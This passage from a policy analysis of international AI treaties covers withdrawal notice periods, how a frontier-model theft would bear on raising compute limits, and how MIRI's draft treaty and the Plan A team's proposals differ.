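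A member could leave sooner because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months so that members could stay ahead of an outside state that was building a frontier data centre. That is fairly short for international law, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A theft could give an outside state that chance if it already had the chips.

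A four-month notice period works better when the margin is large. After stealing a model that raises its yearly gain to 10, the example project needs about 43 months with a thousandfold margin, so the notice period takes up less than a tenth of that time. With a twofold margin, the project needs 4.8 months, so a member that gave notice a month after the theft would still be bound by the agreement when the project finished.

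Past withdrawals have also caused disputes. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognise its departure. A government that left an AI agreement over a theft might face the same doubts about its reasons, especially if it kept the evidence secret to protect its spies.

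### The case for waiting for proof

MIRI would not raise the level because of a theft. Its draft treaty is meant to reduce the risk of human extinction, and a theft does not make stronger models any safer. Finke quotes conditions that MIRI's researchers have proposed for ending the halt, including an "established consensus" that methods for making superintelligence safe actually work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project. The theft of a frontier model would be direct evidence that the controls on proliferation had failed.

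The usual reply to a demand for proof is that it could keep the limit in place forever. Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as unachievable, and Plan A's supporters expect a long halt to collapse before anyone finds a proof. But they don't favour progress regardless of the risk. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody learns how to make stronger AI safe, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A team, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. According to the transparency plan, a leak of weights would not necessarily be fatal, but security will probably be essential once models match the best human experts. A theft at that stage would therefore give both MIRI and the Plan A team a reason to stop.

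MIRI's caution is hardest to dismiss when the parties don't know how much effective compute the forbidden capability needs. The toy case allows three steps because it assumes a margin of exactly three orders of magnitude. If the capability needs a tenth as much as they think, they can take only one step. If it needs 1/32 as much, even the first step would take them below their own minimum.
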